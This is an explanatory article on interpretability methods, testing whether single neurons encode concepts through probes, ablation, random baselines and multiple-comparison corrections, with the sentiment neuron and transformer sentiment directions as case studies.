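# Does a neuron encode a concept? Random baselines and unit ablation as tests

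## What it means to say that a unit encodes a concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and they consist of units, or neurons. For each input, a unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the resulting number, its activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Each of these units outputs one number at each position in the text. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) uses "neuron" in this sense.

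Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit should respond to. Researchers have nevertheless found units whose activations seem to follow something a person could name, such as the sentiment of a text, a bed in a photograph, or a chatbot's refusal of a request. They then report that the unit "encodes" or "represents" the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, defines a concept as a reusable piece of information that stays the same across different contexts.

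"Represents" is an ambiguous verb. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use it and finds three standards. By the loosest, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. A stricter standard also requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals, or that it be in a format the rest of the system could use. The strictest requires that the system actually use the information. Claims about a single unit also raise the questions of whether the unit represents the concept any better than a mixture of units would, and whether the same information is also present elsewhere in the layer.

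### A layer with three units

A small hypothetical network flags texts about sport. Its hidden layer has three units, with the following made-up activations. All texts on a topic produce the same numbers, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Topic of the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cooking | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Law | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the combination equals 4 for sport and 1 for everything else. A single unit is also a direction, with all the weight on that unit, so unit 1 has weights of 1, 0 and 0.

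A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept from activations, without changing the network. For unit 1, the probe could be the rule "sport if the activation is above 2.5". A probe on the whole layer learns a direction and a cut-off. Researchers usually prefer linear probes like these because a powerful enough classifier could extract information that no later layer could. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of every object in view, but in a form that needs much more processing.

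Selectivity measures how much more a unit responds to one class than to the others. The index that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience takes the highest class mean, subtracts the mean of the other classes, and divides by the sum of the two:

selectivity = (highest class mean − mean of the others) / (highest class mean + mean of the others)

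Unit 1 scores (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6 and unit 3 scores 0. For activations that never fall below zero, the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average in every class, to 1, for a unit that is active in one class only. It does not measure everything a unit carries. A unit with activations of 3 for sport, 2 for cooking and 1 for law would tell all three topics apart, which unit 1 cannot do, and yet it would score only 0.33. (The literature on probes also uses "selectivity" for a property of the probe; the word here always refers to units.)

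### Five claims and their controls

"This neuron encodes sport" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts | Control that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The unit's activation predicts the concept | Accuracy on held-out data, compared with accuracy after shuffling the labels |
| Axis-aligned | Single units match the concept better than arbitrary directions in the layer do | The same score for randomly drawn directions |
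| Necessary | Removing the unit damages the behaviour that depends on the concept | Ablation of the unit, compared with ablation of random units |
| Sufficient | Setting this unit alone to the right value produces the behaviour | Forcing the unit's value on inputs that lack the concept |
| Exclusive | Little information about the concept remains outside the unit | A new probe on the remaining units |

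Unit 1 is readable, since the cut-off at 2.5 sorts every text correctly. A unit can be more or less readable. The strictest version, used by Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, requires a unit to activate on all the inputs that fit its description and on no others. A supposed detector of "the years 2000 and 2001" that responds only to "2000" fails that test, even though each of its responses looks right.

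Suppose units 1 and 2 each output 4 for texts about sport and 1 for texts on other topics, while unit 3 always outputs 2. A weighted sum of the three units, with weights a, b and c, equals 4a + 4b + 2c for sport and a + b + 2c for the other topics, a gap of 3(a + b). Unless a + b = 0, a direction drawn at random therefore separates sport from the rest exactly as well as unit 1 does. The layer as a whole carries the concept, and singling out unit 1 adds nothing. But if unit 2 instead varies between 0 and 20 for reasons unrelated to the topic, most random directions mix that variation into the signal and misclassify many texts, while unit 1 still makes no mistakes.

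In some layers, there is no reason to expect individual units to encode concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. Someone could rotate all the embeddings and build the reverse rotation into the weights that follow. Every component would then hold different numbers, but the network would behave exactly as before. Inside an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which rules out such a rotation and makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with units. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and stress that it does not guarantee such alignment.

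Whether a unit is necessary or sufficient depends on how later layers use it. To test necessity, researchers use ablation, which means replacing the unit's activation with zero, its average or its value on another input, and measuring what changes. The method comes from neuroscience. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) explain in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that silencing one chosen neuron is technically hard in a living brain but easy in an artificial network.

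Suppose the next layer adds the activations of units 1 and 2 and flags the text as sport when the total exceeds 6. Sport texts total 8 and other texts total 2. Setting unit 1 to zero lowers the total for sport texts to 4, so none are flagged, which makes unit 1 necessary. It is not sufficient, because forcing it to 4 on a recipe raises the total only to 5. If the threshold is 3 instead, sport texts are still flagged without unit 1, so the unit is no longer necessary. Forcing it to 4 on a recipe now produces a false flag, so it has become sufficient. The activations in an intact run are identical in the two cases, so no probe could distinguish them. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found that in real models, too, the information that units encode differs from the information that the model uses.

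A unit can even be necessary for detecting a concept that can't be read from its activation. Suppose the next layer adds units 1 and 3 and flags a text as sport when the total is above 5. Sport texts total 6, so zeroing unit 3 makes the network miss all of them. Unit 3 nevertheless carries no information about the text, because its activation is always the same. Replacing that activation with its average would change nothing, so the choice of replacement matters. Damage after ablation is therefore weak evidence by itself that a unit encodes a concept.

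Barez and colleagues propose a necessity score, the fraction of the model's performance on a behaviour that is lost when components are ablated, and recommend comparing it with the score for an equal number of random components. They also propose a specificity score, which divides the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. A unit that the network needs for everything it does would score high on necessity and low on specificity.

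Forcing a unit's activation to a chosen value works best when the value is realistic. Huang and colleagues take the value from another input. For example, a language model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. They would replace the unit's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2003 is". If the unit encodes the year, the answer should change to 2004.

People often infer the last property, exclusivity, from an ablation that did damage. Suppose the next layer in the example uses only unit 1, with a threshold of 2. Zeroing unit 1 then destroys the network's ability to flag sport, but unit 2 still holds a perfect copy of the information, which a new probe can find. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) uses a two-unit layer of this kind to argue that such an ablation shows only how fragile the network is to the loss of one component. Jiang reserves the word "necessity"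 for the stronger claim that the network could not do the task without the information. Testing that claim means deleting directions until no new probe succeeds, then comparing the damage with the damage from deleting equally many random directions. The comparison is needed because removing a large part of a layer does harm whatever it contained.

The reverse case is also easy to build. Suppose unit 2's activation varies only for reasons unrelated to the concept, and the next layer gives unit 1 a weight of zero. Unit 1 is then readable, axis-aligned and exclusive, but it has no effect on what the network does.

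### Superposition

A single unit may also represent more than one concept, because a layer can hold more concepts than it has units if it stores them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It works because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. In a small trained network, they found five concepts stored in two dimensions, with the directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Each concept then shows up faintly along its neighbours' directions, but the network can tolerate this interference as long as few of the concepts occur at the same time. Each unit in such a layer takes part in several concepts and responds to unrelated inputs, which researchers call being polysemantic.

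Polysemantic units are common in large language models, but Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in these models is still a hypothesis, since units can become polysemantic even in a layer with enough room for every concept. A polysemantic unit can appear to detect a single concept when the test set contains only one of its concepts.

Distributed storage is also the main alternative to any single-unit account, and a good test should be able to support it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) start with the claim that selective neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function, which no result could refute, and revise it until a result could. In their final version, if the network relies on single units, ablating curve-selective units should lower accuracy on round objects, and lower it more the more selective the units are. If the network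 relies on information spread across units, removing a curve direction that does not coincide with any unit should lower accuracy more than removing the units one by one.

### Why a high score needs a null

Most of these tests produce a score, which is hard to interpret without knowing what scores the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. The distribution of those scores is the null. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, show that it can be far from zero. A linear probe on a language model's activations identified the part of speech of a word with 97.2 percent accuracy. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that only memorising the words could help, and a linear probe still reached 71.2 percent. With a more flexible probe, the two figures were 97.3 and 92.8 percent. A good part of the high part-of-speech score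 reflected what the probe could memorise.

Searching through many units further raises the score that the best one can be expected to reach by chance. A researcher who tests 4,000 units unrelated to a concept at the 5 percent significance level should expect about 200 to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a demonstration of this problem in brain imaging, in which a standard analysis found "responses" to photographs of people in the brain of a dead salmon. A fair test compares the best of thousands of units with the best of the same units under shuffled labels.

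Shuffling labels is one way to build a null. A random-unit baseline runs the same test on units drawn at random from the same network, and a random-direction baseline runs it on random weighted combinations of units. A random-network baseline repeats the whole analysis on a network with random weights. This last baseline matters because probes can decode a good deal even from random features, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of such studies.

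Each null tests something different, and none of them helps when the measurement and the claim concern different things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch as an error separate from bad luck in sampling. In its example, a researcher shows that a concept is linearly decodable and reports that the network computes it. Unit 1 in the last version of the sport network would score far above shuffled labels and random directions, even though the next layer does not use it.

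## The sentiment neuron: deleting one unit and sampling others at random

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported that one unit in a language model tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although they had not trained the model to tell the two apart. The model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was common in language modeling before transformers. It read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, and after each byte it updated a fixed set of numbers that served as its memory of the text so far. It had a single layer of 4,096 units, and the researchers trained it for about a month to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews.

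To find out what the network had learned, they ran labelled reviews through it, recorded the units' values after the last byte, and trained a linear probe (a logistic regression) on those values. The training included a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs towards zero. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, the probe was right 91.8 percent of the time. The previous best was 90.2 percent, from an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the researchers noticed that the probe used surprisingly few units, and then that one of them predicted sentiment by itself.

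On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, a simple cut-off on this unit gave 92.30 percent accuracy, and a probe on all 4,096 units gave 92.88 percent. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that almost all the model's information about sentiment was contained in "a single scalar". But the comparison can't establish that the other units lack this information, because they would also add little accuracy if they held a second copy of it, as unit 2 does in the sport network.

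Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the model generated reviews. The reviews took on the corresponding sentiment, though the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences. This is evidence that the unit is sufficient to control sentiment, but the paper only prints sample reviews, with no success rate and no comparison with fixing other units. The researchers suggest that the network may use a single unit because the LSTM's update rule multiplies each unit's value separately, which may favour axis-aligned representations.

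### Deleting the unit and retraining the classifier

Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest tested the exclusivity claim in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). They used Radford and colleagues' released network and four sets of reviews: SST, IMDB, a set of short film reviews (MR) and a set of customer reviews of products (CR). They split each set into 70 percent for training, 10 percent for choosing settings and 20 percent for testing. For each set, they trained three logistic regressions on the network's final state, one using all the units, one using all except the sentiment neuron, and one using the sentiment neuron alone.

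| Accuracy (%) | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron deleted | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points. On SST, accuracy rose slightly, which Donnelly and Roegiest read as a sign that the unit hinders the classifier there. The rise is weak evidence for that. The standard SST test set has 1,821 sentences, and on a set of that size the rise amounts to two more sentences classified correctly. It is safer to conclude that a classifier can do about as well without the unit as with it.

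The bottom row also shows that the sentiment neuron alone came closest to the full layer on IMDB, the dataset behind the "single scalar" remark, where it scored 0.82 points lower. On the other three datasets it scored at least 3 points lower, which on SST means about 40 percent more errors.

Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network and again found one strongly predictive unit, but with the opposite sign, so high values meant negative reviews. An earlier reproduction by NVIDIA had produced the same reversal.

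Donnelly and Roegiest then repeated the deletion for every unit in turn on SST and IMDB. The most helpful deletion raised SST accuracy to 92.15 percent, but this is the best of 4,096 attempts, so luck may explain it. Deleting several of the apparently harmful units together brought no substantial improvement. They also trained a classifier on each unit alone. Many units predicted sentiment poorly, but a few rivalled the sentiment neuron.

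Next they deleted units cumulatively, starting with the unit that had the highest weight in the full classifier. Accuracy on SST stayed above that of the sentiment neuron alone until about 100 units remained, then dropped steeply. How surprising this is depends on whether "highest" refers to absolute or signed weight, which the paper does not specify. If it means absolute weight, the last 100 units are the ones the full classifier relied on least. If it means signed weight, they include units with large negative weights, which are also informative.

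Random sampling avoids that ambiguity. Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 units drawn at random. The accuracies were approximately normally distributed, and the sentiment neuron's accuracy fell in the lower tail, so most of the random groups did better than the sentiment neuron.

### What the random sample tests

The sentiment neuron's presence in some of the samples does not explain this result. A random sample of 100 of the 4,096 units includes any given unit with probability 100/4,096, or 2.4 percent, so only about 24 of the 1,000 classifiers would have had access to it. The other 976 or so used other units. Together with the deletion results, this is strong evidence against the claim that only the sentiment neuron carries information about sentiment.

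The comparison with 100 random units doesn't show that the sentiment neuron is ordinary, because a classifier with 100 inputs can combine many weak clues. Testing whether the neuron is unusual requires comparing it with other single units, and by that standard it is among the best of the 4,096. It is still a good choice for monitoring sentiment with one number, but deleting it would remove very little of the layer's sentiment information.

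In another experiment, Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence. The accuracy of the classifier on all final-state units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, close to chance. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16 percent. On the longer IMDB reviews, adding one word had little effect, but adding ten lowered accuracy. A classifier trained on each unit's average over the whole text, instead of its final value, still scored about 89 percent on SST after either word was added. The final state thus mostly reflects the end of the text. The experiment did not isolate the sentiment neuron, but Radford and colleagues describe that unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is a narrower concept than the overall sentiment of a review.

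Donnelly and Roegiest removed an input to their own classifier and then retrained it, so it could rely on other units instead. The language model ran unchanged. None of these deletions was therefore an ablation in the sense of the previous section. Testing whether the language model used the sentiment neuron to predict the next character would take an ablation inside that model.

Experiments of that kind can give different results. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) reports that, in LSTMs that predict labels, dropping an arbitrary unit had little effect on overall accuracy, while dropping a unit specialised for a particular label predictably lowered accuracy on that label. Morcos and colleagues ran similar tests on image classifiers.

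Antverg and Belinkov compared the two kinds of evidence within one model, a multilingual transformer with 768 components per word. They ranked the components in three ways, two based on probes and one based on the difference between class averages. The class-average ranking did not give the best probe accuracy, but it was the best at picking components that changed the model's predictions when altered. They also found that a random set of components could beat a supposedly optimal set if the random set was used with a better-suited classifier. Donnelly and Roegiest used logistic regression throughout, so differences between classifiers do not affect their comparison.

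### How weak units add up

A simple model shows how little each of 100 units has to contribute. Suppose that half the reviews are positive, and that a unit's activation follows a bell curve in each class, with different means but the same standard deviation. Signal detection theory calls the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = (mean for positive reviews − mean for negative reviews) / standard deviation

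The best cut-off lies halfway between the means, at a distance of d′/2 standard deviations from each. The share of reviews on the correct side is

accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Since Φ(1.2) is about 0.885, the sentiment neuron's 88.5 percent on SST corresponds to a d′ of about 2.4.

If n units have the same d′ and independent noise, adding their activations multiplies the gap between the class means by n but the standard deviation by only √n, because the noise partly cancels. The sum's d′ is therefore √n times that of a single unit. With 100 units, each needs a d′ of only 0.24 to match the sentiment neuron. Such a unit alone would be right Φ(0.12), or about 55 percent, of the time, so nobody who examined it in isolation would say that it encodes sentiment.

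The noise can't be independent across the whole layer. If it were, the same formula would give 4,096 such units a d′ of 64 × 0.24 ≈ 15 and practically no mistakes, but the real classifier got 8 percent of the SST sentences wrong. The deletion results are also evidence against independence. The sentiment neuron has a d′ of 2.4, and the other 4,095 units together have a d′ of about 2.8. With independent noise, combining them would give √(2.4² + 2.8²) ≈ 3.7, or 97 percent accuracy. The full layer's accuracy was 91.76 percent, no better than without the sentiment neuron, so the information in that unit must be largely redundant.

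Units share noise when the same reviews mislead many of them at once. Some reviews are simply hard. Donnelly and Roegiest found that 30 to 40 percent of the errors overlapped between the classifiers using final values and those using averages. One example was a sentence that describes a film as several famous writers and directors thrown into a blender. If the noise of every pair of units has the same correlation ρ, the d′ of the sum becomes

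pooled d′ = d′ × √n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The next table applies this formula. The middle column gives the accuracy that each of 100 equal units needs on its own for the group to match the sentiment neuron's 88.5 percent. The last column gives the accuracy that 4,096 such units would reach together.

| Noise correlation ρ | Accuracy needed from each unit alone | Accuracy of 4,096 such units |
|---|---|---|
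| 0 | 55% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 59% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 62% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 89% |

A correlation of about 0.03 would fit both the success of the random groups and the full layer's 92 percent ceiling. Real units are not all equally good, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of the network's true correlations. Even small correlations matter a great deal once there are many units. Large groups of units stop improving because the pooled d′ approaches d′/√ρ as n grows.

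Neuroscientists had worked on the same problem for decades. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* recounts that early studies often found single neurons that detected a faint stimulus as well as the whole animal did. This was puzzling because an animal that pools many neurons should do better than any one of them. Correlated noise is one proposed explanation. In the model of hearing in *Auditory Frequency and Intensity Discrimination Explained Using a Cortical Population Rate Code*, the pooled d′ is about 70 percent higher with no correlation than with a correlation of 0.25. Shared noise does the most damage when it looks just like the signal. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* explains that adding neurons can't average such noise away.

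Correlated noise can also improve a group's accuracy. Suppose two units each have a d′ of 0.24, but one rises with positive sentiment and the other falls. If both also fluctuate with the length of the review, giving their noise a correlation of 0.9, subtracting one from the other cancels most of the fluctuation and leaves the sentiment. The difference has a d′ of 0.24 × √(2/(1 − 0.9)) ≈ 1.07, so two units that are each 55 percent accurate reach 70 percent together. A unit's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to a group. *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* describes similar cases with two pools of neurons that prefer different stimuli, where positive correlations cut the error rate by orders of magnitude.

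### Removing a sentiment direction inside the model

Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in language modelling, and researchers now look for sentiment in directions rather than single units. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. As with the word embeddings discussed earlier, nothing in its design makes concepts line up with individual components.

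Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small and several Pythia models, all tiny by 2026 standards. They used five methods on template sentences about films, with positive or negative adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions were similar, with cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). None of the directions was concentrated in a few components, so these models had no single sentiment unit in the residual stream.

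They then tested whether the largest of the models, Pythia-2.8b, relied on the sentiment direction to classify reviews. They gave it SST reviews followed by the words "Review Sentiment:" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. They then removed the component along the sentiment direction from the residual stream, at every position and in every layer. Accuracy fell to 62 percent. Chance is 50 percent, so the model lost 76 percent of its margin over chance. Removing random directions instead changed the results by less than 1 percent.

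Here the researchers changed the model's activations and read its answer directly. They did not retrain a classifier, and the later layers could use only the information that remained. The result is therefore evidence that the model needed the direction they removed, which Donnelly and Roegiest's deletions could not provide for the sentiment neuron. It shows that a model can depend heavily on a concept that no single unit represents. It does not strengthen the case for the sentiment neuron, because it concerns a direction spread over many components in a different kind of network.

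A related experiment on Pythia-1.4b is closer to a test of sufficiency. Tigges and colleagues paired positive with negative reviews and swapped only the value along the sentiment direction, in a single layer. This reversed the model's answer in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for a random direction. The sentiment direction in that test was found by searching for the one with the greatest effect on the output. Directions from the four simpler methods reversed the answer in only 12 to 17 percent of cases.

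The position of the information also matters. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, reports that removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 percent, nearly half the full effect. The model apparently collects the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark that follows it. Similarly, OpenAI noticed in 2017 that the sentiment neuron's value changed greatly at the ends of sentences and phrases, even after words with no sentiment of their own.

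Removing a random direction is a weak control for the ablation. In a residual stream with 2,560 components, like Pythia-2.8b's, a random direction contains on average only 1/2,560 of an activation's squared length if the activations have no preferred direction. Removing it barely changes anything, so almost any direction the model uses heavily would look important by comparison.

The same problem affects a more recent result on larger models. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, removed a direction running from unpleasant to pleasant emotion from three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on SST fell by 5.5 to 37.2 points, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. Radwan measured accuracy with a classifier trained on the intact activations and not retrained after the removal. Unlike Donnelly and Roegiest's classifier, this one couldn't adapt to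 the loss, but its accuracy still doesn't show what answer the model itself would have given.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, examined the random control in two small Qwen2.5 models. Removing the seven-dimensional space spanned by eight emotion directions lowered the models' accuracy at classifying tweets by more than 9 points, while removing random seven-dimensional spaces lowered it by less than 1 point. But removing the emotion space also changed the activations far more. In the larger model, it changed 8.10 percent of their squared length, against 0.35 percent for a random space. When Khan and colleagues scaled down the emotion removal until the two changes were equally large, it lowered accuracy by only 2.39 points more than random removal in the smaller model and 1.10 points more in the larger. On SST the differences were below 0.7 points,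 and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Matching the size of the changes also has a drawback. The squared length of the change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so equal changes mean removing only about √(0.35/8.10), or a fifth, of the emotion component in the larger model and about two fifths in the smaller one. Most of the information remains, so the small loss is compatible with a model that relies heavily on it. A better control would fully remove directions that are unrelated to sentiment but carry as much of the activation as the emotion space does. Khan and colleagues leave controls fitted to the model's own activations to future work.

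## What chance alone produces

The figure of 1/2,560 given above for Pythia-2.8b follows from a general rule about random directions, which takes only simple geometry to derive. Let c be a concept's direction and u a random direction in a layer of d units, both scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is u·c. Turning the whole space changes no angles, so one can turn it until c points along the first axis. The cosine is then just u₁, the first component of u. Since u has length 1, its squared components add up to 1:

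u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² = 1

If every direction is equally likely, no axis is special and all d terms have the same average. That average must be 1/d, so

E[(u·c)²] = 1/d

where E stands for the average over random directions. In a layer of 4,096 units, the typical (root-mean-square) cosine is 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees. The cosines follow a bell curve almost exactly, and 95 percent of them lie between −0.031 and 0.031. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) shows that the same holds within a large set of random directions: in high dimensions, most of the angles between them are close to 90 degrees.

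### The best of many

Someone looking for a concept neuron reports the best match rather than a typical one. Suppose a concept's direction is random relative to the units of a 4,096-unit layer. Its cosines with the units' axes are then 4,096 draws from the bell curve above. The largest usually lies about 3.8 standard deviations from zero, which is a cosine of 3.8/64 ≈ 0.06. O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2016) prove in *Eigenvectors of random matrices* that the largest component of a random direction is at most of the order of √(2 ln d / d), which is 0.064 here.

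By luck alone, the best unit matches the concept almost four times as well as a typical random direction. The fair comparison is with the best of 4,096 random directions, which also reaches about 0.06. A random rotation of the layer gives that many directions at once.

A random direction can also appear to depend on few units. O'Rourke and colleagues' results imply that the largest quarter of its components hold about 72 percent of its squared length, and the largest half about 93 percent. Finding that a quarter of the units hold most of a concept direction's squared length is therefore not evidence that the network stores the concept in a small group of units.

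### Correlations found by searching

The same geometry applies to correlations. If we subtract the average from a unit's activations on N examples, and do the same for the labels, the two lists are vectors in N dimensions and their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) describes finding the largest chance correlation as equivalent to finding which of many random points on a sphere lies closest to the north pole.

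The number of examples now takes the place of d. With 1,000 examples and no signal, a typical correlation is about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032, and correlations beyond ±0.062 are significant at the 5 percent level. Among 4,096 independent units, about 205 pass that threshold by chance, and the largest correlation is about 3.8 times the typical size, or 0.12. Searching a hundred times as many units would raise the largest correlation only to about 0.15, while using a hundred times as many examples would cut it to 0.012.

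Combining several selected units produces even higher correlations by chance. In Fan and colleagues' approximation for independent variables, the squared correlation of the best combination of s variables is the sum of the s largest squared draws, divided by N. For the best ten of 4,096 units and 1,000 examples, this gives a correlation of about 0.33 with pure noise labels. In their genetics example, a standard procedure selected 25 of 47,292 measurements on 90 people, which together predicted the activity of one gene with a correlation of 0.92. Judging that result requires knowing how well the best 25 measurements would fit noise.

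Real units are not independent. The average number of false positives is still 205, but the actual number varies much more because correlated units pass or fail together. The largest correlation changes less. When Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 variables, making half of them strongly correlated with one another changed the largest correlation only modestly. Shuffling the labels accounts for the dependence between units because it leaves their correlations with one another unchanged.

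### Correcting for the search

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 4,096 units, a p-value must be below 0.05/4,096 ≈ 0.000012, which with 1,000 examples requires a correlation of about 0.14. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5 percent, whether or not the units are independent. However, the correction misses many weak but real signals. A unit with a true correlation of 0.10 would pass the uncorrected threshold nearly 90 percent of the time, but would pass the corrected threshold little more than 10 percent of the time.

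False-discovery-rate correction is less strict than Bonferroni's. It allows some false positives but limits their share of the units that pass. In the Benjamini–Hochberg version, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/4,096. The units with the k smallest p-values pass. If k is 100, the cut-off is about 0.0012. Chance alone puts about five of 4,096 units below that value, so about five of the 100 are probably false positives. This correction is usually better for listing candidate units, while Bonferroni's is better for testing a claim about one particular unit.

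*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows what happens without either correction. It correlates a random-weight network's activations with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and many of the correlations have p-values below 0.05. Each is weak, and according to the paper, they are unlikely to remain significant after correction.

A corrected p-value can show that a unit's score exceeds what chance would produce, but it doesn't measure how strong the signal is. The top unit in a search scores highest partly by chance, so its score is too high even when the signal is real. Choosing the unit on one part of the data and measuring it on another corrects for this. In the example without a signal, the top unit's correlation would drop from 0.12 to about zero, give or take 0.03. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call for the same split when scoring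 verbal descriptions of neurons. Writing a description to fit a neuron's strongest examples is also a search, so the description should be scored on different examples.

### Concept neurons on held-out data

The drop can be large in practice. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The audit included a search for MLP neurons that respond to a single concept. In a representative model, the best neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to select them, but only about 2 on held-out data. By the formula applied earlier to the sentiment neuron, accuracy fell from 99.9 to 84 percent. For several concepts, the held-out score was below a null built by putting made-up concepts through the same analysis.

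Small samples can easily inflate the best unit's score. Suppose a researcher tests 4,096 units that carry no signal, using eight sentences about a concept and eight others. The best unit will typically show a d′ of about 2.5, slightly higher than the sentiment neuron's 2.4 on SST.

Wu and colleagues also fixed the most selective neurons at set values while the model was writing. This degraded the text without introducing the concept, so they conclude that these neurons are not sufficient to produce it. A direction spread over many units worked better. When they added a "Paris" direction to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, a neutral story about a woman drinking her morning coffee moved to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower. The story stayed fluent when the added vector was 0.2 times as long as the residual stream vector, but at 0.35 it collapsed into repetitions of "Paris".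 Fixing a neuron at too extreme a value could do similar damage, so the failed intervention is weaker evidence against the neurons than the drop on held-out data.

A researcher can also tune the layer and strength of an intervention until something works. Wu and colleagues therefore selected them on some concepts and tested them on others. On five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 71 and 100 percent of 24 concepts passed the controls. A concept passed if its direction made words for that concept more likely relative to words for a paired concept, the paired concept's direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither. With a hand-picked layer and strength and fewer concepts, the pass rate ranged from 25 to 88 percent across models.

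Held-out data can rule out neurons that scored well by luck, but it can't correct a biased selection rule. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that track the size of a number. When they ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, the activations of all the top neurons rose or fell steadily as the number increased. This was inevitable, because a neuron that responds most to numbers around 18 has a low linear correlation. When they used a rule that also allowed for peaks, they found neurons with bell-shaped responses in every model they tested.

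### When a random direction is too easy to beat

The 1/d result also affects the random-direction control for ablation. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) studied 17 concepts in 29 language models. For each concept, Henry averaged a layer's activations over about 250 sentences that express it and over 250 matched sentences that do not, and took the difference between the two averages as the concept's direction. Henry then removed this direction from the residual stream and measured the remaining separation between the two classes of sentences in the model's final layer. The separation fell by 66.3 percent on average. Removing a random direction lowered it by 0.07 percent.

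The median ratio between the two effects was about 2,550, but this mostly reflects the width of the layers. The squared overlap between a random direction and the concept's direction averages 1/d, where d is the layer's width, so the ratio is roughly the concept's effect multiplied by d. If removing a concept's direction had the same effect in a layer of 512 units and in one of 5,120, the ratio would still be about ten times as large in the wider layer. In Henry's data, doubling the width roughly doubled the ratio, so Henry does not treat the ratio as a measure of how specific the effect is.

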